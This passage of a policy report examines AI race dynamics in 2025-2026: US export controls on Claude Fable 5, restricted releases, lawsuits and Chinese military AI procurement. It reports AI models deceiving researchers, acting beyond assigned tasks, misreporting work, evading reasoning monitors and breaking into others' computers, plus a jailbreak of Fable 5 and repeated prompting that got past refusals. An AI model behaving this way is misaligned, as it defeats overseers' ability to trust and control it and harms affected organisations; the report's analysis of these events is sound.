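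California is also testing whether older laws can be used against AI developers. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, claiming that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found.

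In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". His accusation concerns commercial pressure, not rivalry with China. If he wins, developers will have more reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. A duty to meet a stated minimum would avoid that problem, because a company couldn't escape it by promising less.

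These laws cover military uses much less than civilian ones. The EU's act doesn't apply to AI systems that are solely for military, defence or national security purposes, but a company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army still has duties for the civilian product. California's law excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's framework therefore doesn't have to cover the dangers of anything the Pentagon may lawfully do with a model, and the "any lawful use" clause permits the same range of uses. For those uses, the public has to rely on federal law, the Pentagon's own policies and whatever limits the developer managed to keep in its contract.

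## Decisions to release or hold back models, 2025–2026

If rivalry between states lowers safeguards, one would expect developers to test new models for less time and release them sooner, with their government's encouragement. At least two developers did hurry in 2025, although the reasons given were commercial. In 2026, however, fear of foreign rivals mostly led the US government to slow releases down.

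### Shorter testing in spring 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with the upcoming o3. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can speed up a fixed list of questions, but testers still need time to experiment when looking for new ways to misuse a model.

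Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later, when the public was already using it. The company had promised in 2023 to report publicly on what its new models could and couldn't do. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model, but that the release was experimental and the documentation would follow when the model became generally available.

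As far as outsiders can tell, commercial rivalry explains both cases. Neither OpenAI nor Google cited China or national security. The evidence about OpenAI comes from anonymous sources, however, and Google's late paperwork doesn't prove that it skipped any tests.

### Who held models back in 2026

| Decision | Who made it | Legal force | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Claude Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations | Anthropic | None | The model's skill at exploiting software flaws |
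| Spring: objection to adding another 70 organisations | The White House | No published order | National security and limited computing power |
| 12 June: licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | Binding, with civil and criminal penalties | Possible use by foreign military intelligence |
| 26 June: GPT-5.6 Sol goes to approved customers only | OpenAI, at the administration's request | None | The model's cyber capabilities |
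| September: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI | None | The model exceeded its authority and reported poorly on its work |

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. Such a model can help software companies fix their products or help criminals and foreign intelligence agencies break into them. Anthropic gave the model to a limited group so that its members could patch their software first.

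Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous models covers those that could greatly speed up AI research, so it doesn't explain this decision. But the decision fits the 2013 model of a race, in which a developer with a clear lead can be careful and still win. OpenAI described its GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, but that was in late June, more than two months later.

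According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to the preview, partly on national security grounds. It also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. This second concern was about the government's own access to the model, and would have applied whether or not the model was dangerous.

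Officials also asked to see other companies' models early. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test versions with few or no guardrails before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but called off the ceremony, saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned him to object (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

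As predicted, a president gave up a stricter rule because he feared losing a race. However, the executives who objected also had a commercial interest in avoiding product delays.

On 2 June Trump signed a narrower order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with three main parts:

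- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities.
- Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Developers and the government choose those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure.

Because the trusted partners get access first, the public could wait longer than 30 days. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

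Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold. It also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether the NSA applies the threshold equally to every company.

The order binds federal agencies, but developers may decline to take part. Trump stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer covers only that section, so officials could still require a licence under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

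### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave a small number of trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, for defensive work. Fable's classifiers blocked many requests about cybersecurity, including some that were probably harmless. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the government beforehand, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

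Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

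Anthropic didn't comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States. Anthropic's foreign-national employees also lost access. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

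Lutnick used a power over emerging technologies granted by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an export control expert who said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use Claude remotely, on servers that Anthropic controls, and export rules generally don't cover remote access. The department lifted the requirement before any court ruled on whether the power applied.

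Two news agencies saw the letter and described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg reported, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both accounts could be true if the letter named the danger without giving evidence of it. So the legal grounds for the restrictions came from rivalry between states, but the letter doesn't show how seriously officials took this particular risk.

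Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the risk was small because the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. It later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, cutting off foreigners' access to Fable did not deny China anything it could have gained from this jailbreak.

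Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others agreed with its conclusion. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

The government's case for caution rests mainly on the risk that a later jailbreak might reveal something worse. Amazon found a weakness within two days of the release, and Anthropic expected someone eventually to find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. A short pause to look for worse weaknesses would therefore have been defensible.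 But it's hard to see why it should have depended on the user's nationality, given that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and that Anthropic already blocked adversaries.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with stricter safeguards than before. A new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also made new safety commitments, promising to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, report serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for official tests.

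It isn't clear why officials lifted the export controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions worries that foreign rivals would gain ground while a leading American model was unavailable, but presents this as outside analysis. It also says it is unconfirmed that officials imposed the controls because a group linked to China might exploit the jailbreak. If both explanations are true, fear of China was a reason for imposing the controls and for lifting them.

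### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos. It offered the model only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office had raised concerns, according to TechSpot (2026). The Next Web (2026) called it the first frontier model an American company had launched under a government-managed access list.

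OpenAI's own safety framework didn't require this. The company had judged Sol to be below its "Critical" level for cyberattack because, in tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs but didn't turn them into a complete attack. The government asked for more caution than OpenAI had promised. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

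OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and no law required it to agree. But it agreed two weeks after Anthropic had refused a similar request and lost access to its own product. A person familiar with the Fable order had predicted that companies would comply, telling Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and calling the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar criticism in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), saying that the United States had had an informal licensing system since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. A company would at least know what it had to prove under a formal system, and could appeal. Under the informal one, OpenAI couldn't know in advance which customers officials would accept or how long they would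 restrict the model.

The administration approved a broad release, and OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July (Quartz, 2026), only 13 days after the preview began.

### David Sacks and the cost of delay

The restrictions on Sol divided people who had agreed that America should develop AI quickly. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had described a race for "global dominance" and promised to remove regulations that slowed companies. Sacks wrote on X that this strategy was right and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

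Sacks's side argues that American developers improve quickly because they keep overtaking one another. A company that has to wait for permission each time it gets ahead has less to gain from doing so. Washington can't impose the same wait on Chinese developers, so customers who want the best available model may turn to them. Axios noted that use of Chinese open models had recently surged, although it linked this to customers trying to cut costs.

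Those who favoured restrictions feared giving a hostile state a weapon. TechSpot reports that the administration wanted American intelligence agencies to find the threats before malicious actors and rogue governments could use the model. A wide release also carries the risk of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A foreign company that can use an American model freely can collect those answers in large numbers, which might shrink the lead that Sacks wants to protect. Keeping a model from the public wouldn't stop spies from stealing its weights, because preventing theft depends on the developer's security.

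Fear of China can support either restricting a new model or releasing it, and the disagreement depends largely on how far behind Chinese developers are. Suppose American companies need eight weeks with the model to find and fix their most dangerous flaws. If Chinese developers are 20 weeks behind, restricting the model for eight weeks lets the defenders finish in time, and there is little reason to restrict it for longer. But if Chinese developers have already caught up, a hostile state can attack from the first day, while defenders outside the approved group have to wait.

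In mid-June an administration official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos. But later that month Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, thought China might be closer to a model equivalent to Mythos than many policymakers hoped, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. If the evaluations are right, the case for long restrictions is weak, though a delay of a few weeks might still be useful to the owners of power grids and hospitals.

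The restrictions also raised financial concerns, which are a reason to oppose delay even if China is far behind. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" because investors might value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products. Some investors and executives objected mainly to the uncertainty. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build a business around "a moving target". Anthropic likewise wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

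### OpenAI releases Astra and shelves its successor

In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyberattack. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

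OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. It doesn't forbid release once those safeguards are in place, so OpenAI could launch Astra without breaking this promise if its safeguards were adequate, which the company judges for itself.

In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, an ordinary product that it also rated Critical, the most dangerous category, to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers and to developers. It cost half as much as the previous Terra, and OpenAI's example of suitable work was copying invoices into accounting software. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra, so most users shouldn't be able to reach the dangerous abilities. But many more people can now look for a jailbreak, and a rating that once suggested a reason to stop now calls for a list of precautions instead.

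OpenAI did hold back one model that autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in tests and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

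OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while competing hard with Anthropic, though no public order required it to. The decision is evidence that a race doesn't always hurry a developer. The attack on Hugging Face in July had shown how much damage an agent could do by ignoring its limits. But the model's faults would also have made it a poor product, because a business doesn't want software that opens its applications without permission and then misreports what it did. Caution and commercial interest both favored holding the model back. They are more likely to conflict over a model that serves its paying customers well but could help someone else build a weapon.

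The delay lasted about seven weeks. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The timing is consistent with a commercial explanation but doesn't prove one.

OpenAI's safety report leaves some doubt about whether the new model fixed the old problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages from the report showing that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading the programs that monitor its written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI hasn't publicly compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1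 Astra, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse on these points.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. thezvi praised the company for admitting the rating but doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

### Fewer limits for the government, more for everyone else

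On 5 June, between signing the order on frontier models and restricting Fable, the administration told its agencies to adopt AI faster. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told them to make the most advanced frontier models available to national security staff "without delay". He gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules, so that staff would no longer have weaker models than the public.

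The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, unless an official grants an exception of up to a year. The memorandum binds agencies and affects developers through their contracts. A developer that reserves the right to switch off its model when a customer crosses a red line would have trouble meeting these terms.

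Trump gave rivalry between states as his reason. Without naming China, he wrote that America's competitors were using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, and that he wanted a "decisive and enduring AI advantage".

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. If the new version is looser, the Pentagon will have a reason to test OpenAI's claim that its contract is tied to the old version.

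Commentators disagreed about how cautious the memorandum was. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said it paid only "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare considered it part of a more careful approach because it requires rigorous testing and forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The testing is a safeguard against unreliable weapons, but the surveillance rule mostly repeats existing prohibitions and doesn't restrict lawful analysis of Americans' personal data, the use that worried Anthropic.

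The contrast is clearest in what officials wanted models to refuse. In June the Commerce Department removed its controls on Fable only after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block more requests. Yet around the start of the same year, according to OpenAI, the Pentagon had asked for models with "minimal refusal rates" in proposed contract language. These demands came from different departments with different responsibilities, but Trump signed both of the June documents within four days.

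The two demands are compatible because a government can lower the safeguards on its own use while raising them on everyone else's, and rivalry between states gives it a motive for both. Governments routinely keep powerful weapons for their own forces while denying them to others, and a state that fears China has reason to want Mythos for its own hackers and to keep it from China's. The formal models leave this out because each player in them chooses a single level of safety.

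A stricter release policy doesn't make up for a looser military contract. Restrictions on Fable or Sol may protect Americans from foreign hackers, but not from AI surveillance by their own government.

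## Chinese developers and the Chinese state

American officials and executives who talk about an AI race usually mean a race with China. Whether China is racing too depends on what its government wants from AI and on whether Chinese developers could keep a safety commitment that their government disliked.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, was one of the few Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that those that did not sign may still have been interested.

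In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. They promised to attack their own models to look for severe threats, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up teams to manage the risks. The Carnegie Endowment found the wording similar to that of the Seoul commitments. The summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) also lists data protection and safety research, but no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high.

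Chinese developers' promises about catastrophic risk remain voluntary, while the state's binding rules cover other risks. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators have had to register them with the government, and they had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares the process to licensing and says that it tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

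Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, also wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) uses the framework to assess frontier models in seven areas of risk, including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. It sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones, much as American developers use capability thresholds. Because the framework belongs to a research institute, it does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

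Neither of those companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey of safety practices. Z.ai has disclosed more about at least one model, publishing GLM-5.3's scores on two tests of hacking skill. Foreign governments have also tested Chinese models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, so the testers asked again until it complied. British and American testers later found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

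The December commitments, like the American ones of 2023, don't appear to tie a model's release to its test results, so these results don't prove that anyone broke a promise.

### Looser licences and a two-week delay

There is no public record of a Chinese developer withdrawing one of the December 2024 promises. The promises set no thresholds that a company might later find inconvenient, so they contained less to withdraw than Anthropic's old policy did.

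However, some Chinese developers have loosened their licences. In its database of models, the research group Epoch AI classes the weights of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, as open with restrictions on use, and those of DeepSeek-V3.2, released a year later, as unrestricted. Moonshot's Kimi models changed in the same way between November 2025 and January 2026. Epoch's labels don't specify which uses the older licences ruled out. The most likely motive is commercial, since a developer that wants others to build on its model has good reason to remove restrictions.

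Z.ai became more cautious in August 2026. It announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Security partners it had vetted would test the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. They can keep that rule indefinitely, whereas Z.ai lost control of GLM-5.3 when it published the weights.

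Two weeks was not long enough to make GLM-5.3 harmless. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the model could attack flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had fixed in public but not yet on users' computers. It produced working attacks for six releases at about $1,000 each.

Still, a Chinese developer delayed a product on safety grounds while American competitors were ahead of it. The delay may not have been entirely its own idea, because Chinese officials had recently discussed limits on overseas access with Z.ai and other companies.

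### What the Chinese army is buying

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied two sets of public documents from the People's Liberation Army. One contains thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, according to CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). The other contains 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in those years. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reports that 1,560 organisations won at least one contract and 338 won more than one.

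Among the 338 contract winners that CSET examined closely, firms that declared no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* still describes state-owned companies as the leaders in this market. Two-thirds of the firms that declared no state ownership were founded after 2010. Many advertised products with both civilian and military uses, so they seem to have wanted the army as a customer.

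Both sets end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous, so evidence about its models comes from later documents. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models (Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*). Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from that year and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. CSET researchers have since reviewed requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

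The army's demand for AI is real, but tenders don't show whether the products arrived or worked. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes only that the army has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. Some early uses of DeepSeek's models were mundane, in military hospitals and support units. Public notices also leave out secret purchases, which probably include some of the most important ones.

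A tender that names DeepSeek doesn't show that the company supplied anything. A defence contractor can download DeepSeek's weights and adapt them without speaking to the company, as Chinese military researchers did with Meta's Llama. DeepSeek didn't answer Reuters' questions about military use.

### Could a Chinese developer refuse the army?

Once a developer has published its weights under an unrestricted licence, it can no longer refuse to let an army use them. A Chinese developer would face Anthropic's choice only if the army wanted more than the published weights, such as a secret model, help from its engineers or a version trained for a particular weapon.

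A Chinese developer that resisted the state would be in a much weaker legal position than Anthropic. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Communist Party also oversees the courts, so the developer could hardly expect a judge to suspend its punishment, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), the party-state binds advanced models to its own governance and shapes how developers align, deploy and export them.

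No Chinese developer has publicly refused a military request as Anthropic did. The army may never have asked for anything a developer objected to, or a company with objections may raise them privately. Outsiders therefore can't count on Chinese engineers' scruples to limit the army, though the lack of public refusals doesn't show that the engineers have none.

Beijing has used its power over AI companies most openly to keep technology in the country. It forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese roots. Three unnamed people told Reuters that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026 to discuss restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that American models such as Mythos had added to the officials' concern.

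In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover AI agents designed for national defence and the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, such as two trillion parameters. Research and open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). Public consultation ran until 15 November, according to Shivam (2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

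The proposal resembles the American licence requirement for Claude Fable 5. In both countries, officials cited security as a reason to keep a model from foreigners while their own armed forces sought more AI. The Chinese controls may turn out to be mild. DeepSeek and MiniMax soon received approval to publish models and authorise their use overseas, according to a state media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* also reports that leaders of Chinese AI companies said the government hadn't pressed them to stop publishing weights.

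A Chinese developer can therefore make safety promises that the state likes or doesn't care about, and the state might enforce some of them. But a promise to deny the army a model would last only as long as the state allowed it. The same promise from an American developer is more secure, though the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic has narrowed the difference.

### Does Beijing want the most capable AI or the most widely used?

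American developers often describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. In *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argues that Chinese companies are mostly competing instead to do more with less computing power, get AI into wide use and build it into physical products. He names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions who do talk about AGI.

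The main official evidence for this view is "AI Plus", a plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. It aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition*. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor, said at Davos that the plan never mentions AGI, and that the government understands AGI's importance but puts more emphasis on adoption (Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*).

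The Jamestown Foundation, by contrast, thinks the same plan put "AGI-linked targets" into China's modernisation programme. It traces this aim to a 2018 Politburo session led by Xi Jinping, which treated frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power, and to local AGI initiatives that began in 2020. In its view, adoption and frontier research support each other, because adoption brings in money and political support and frontier research keeps China from depending on foreign technology.

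The absence of the word "AGI" is weak evidence about whether the government is pursuing it. A plan about adoption would naturally discuss adoption, and a government could pursue AGI under another name or in secret. Jamestown's evidence has a similar weakness, because a local government can put "AGI" in the title of an initiative to attract funding for ordinary software. China's 2017 national plan already aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, as the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes, but a country could lead in AI without building a superintelligence.

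Spending is harder to fake. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A state determined to reach AGI first would presumably try to close that gap, but China may be trying and failing because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to it. Alibaba announced in September 2026 that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, which suggests it wants to build more than cheap, efficient products.

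High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) describes Chinese researchers and executives who talk openly about AGI, and policymakers who seem less focused on a race to it than Americans are. The evidence fits this description better than it fits a national race to superintelligence. It is also consistent with a government that lets its companies pursue AGI and would quickly change its priorities if one of them came close.

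### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI found that the best open models, those with published weights, trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch combines many tests into one score for each model. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model has to win only 5 per cent of simulated comparisons to count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap rose to six months.

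In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. The 2025 predecessors of GLM-5.2 had been six to ten months behind.

| Comparison | Average or range of the gap |
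|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

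The first three rows compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models private. Epoch AI's comparison, in the last row, is by country, but it too relies on models that outsiders can test, and developers in either country may have better ones that they haven't released.

Test scores also have problems. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, perhaps because developers of open models train harder for the public tests. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, since testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which can make them perform worse. Interconnects criticises both Epoch's measure and the US government's for using simple test set-ups instead of the coding tools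 the models were trained to use.

An army's strength in AI also depends on its chips, its data and whether its officers use the software well, so even a perfect comparison of models would not measure the gap between the two states. A country with slightly weaker models could be ahead in using them. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

The figures do help with the dispute over American release restrictions, because a gap of four to seven months on hacking would give defenders time to repair their software before a comparable Chinese model appeared. The tests also don't support the two evaluations, cited by Axios in June 2026, that found Chinese systems had already caught up. The joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models, though better than GLM-5.2.

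### What follows for American promises

If the Chinese government wants the most capable AI and is only months behind, the formal models of a race apply fairly directly. American developers would have reason to fear that their country could lose its lead during a long pause. Even then, a gap of several months would allow some caution and would not justify dropping every safety promise.

If Beijing mainly wants wide adoption, an American developer that weakens a pause commitment because of China is acting on a mistaken belief about China. Acting on that belief could make it true, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned. Chinese officials were already reacting to Mythos when they discussed controls on Chinese models, and they could decide that China needs a model like it.

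Rivalry with China can put pressure on use restrictions even if China isn't pursuing AGI or superintelligence, because an army can benefit from ordinary models. If Chinese units use these models to plan operations and sort intelligence, the Pentagon has reason to want the same capabilities quickly. The procurement documents support that demand much better than they support weakening commitments to pause development.

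Chinese developers also put commercial pressure on American ones. In June 2026, as Washington's order took Anthropic's best models offline, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, and its shares rose by almost 33 per cent in a day (Chang, in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*). Chinese models can also be cheaper to use. AISI calculated that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's. An American developer that cuts its testing short to keep customers from switching to DeepSeek is responding to a cheaper competitor, and would have the same reason if DeepSeek were in France.

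## Pauses in training and proposals to slow down together

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work on their most advanced models while competitors in the United States and China carried on. Rivalry therefore doesn't always make developers go faster, but both companies stopped after their models had broken into other organisations' computers, so they had reasons to pause that had little to do with rivals.

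### The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's breaches

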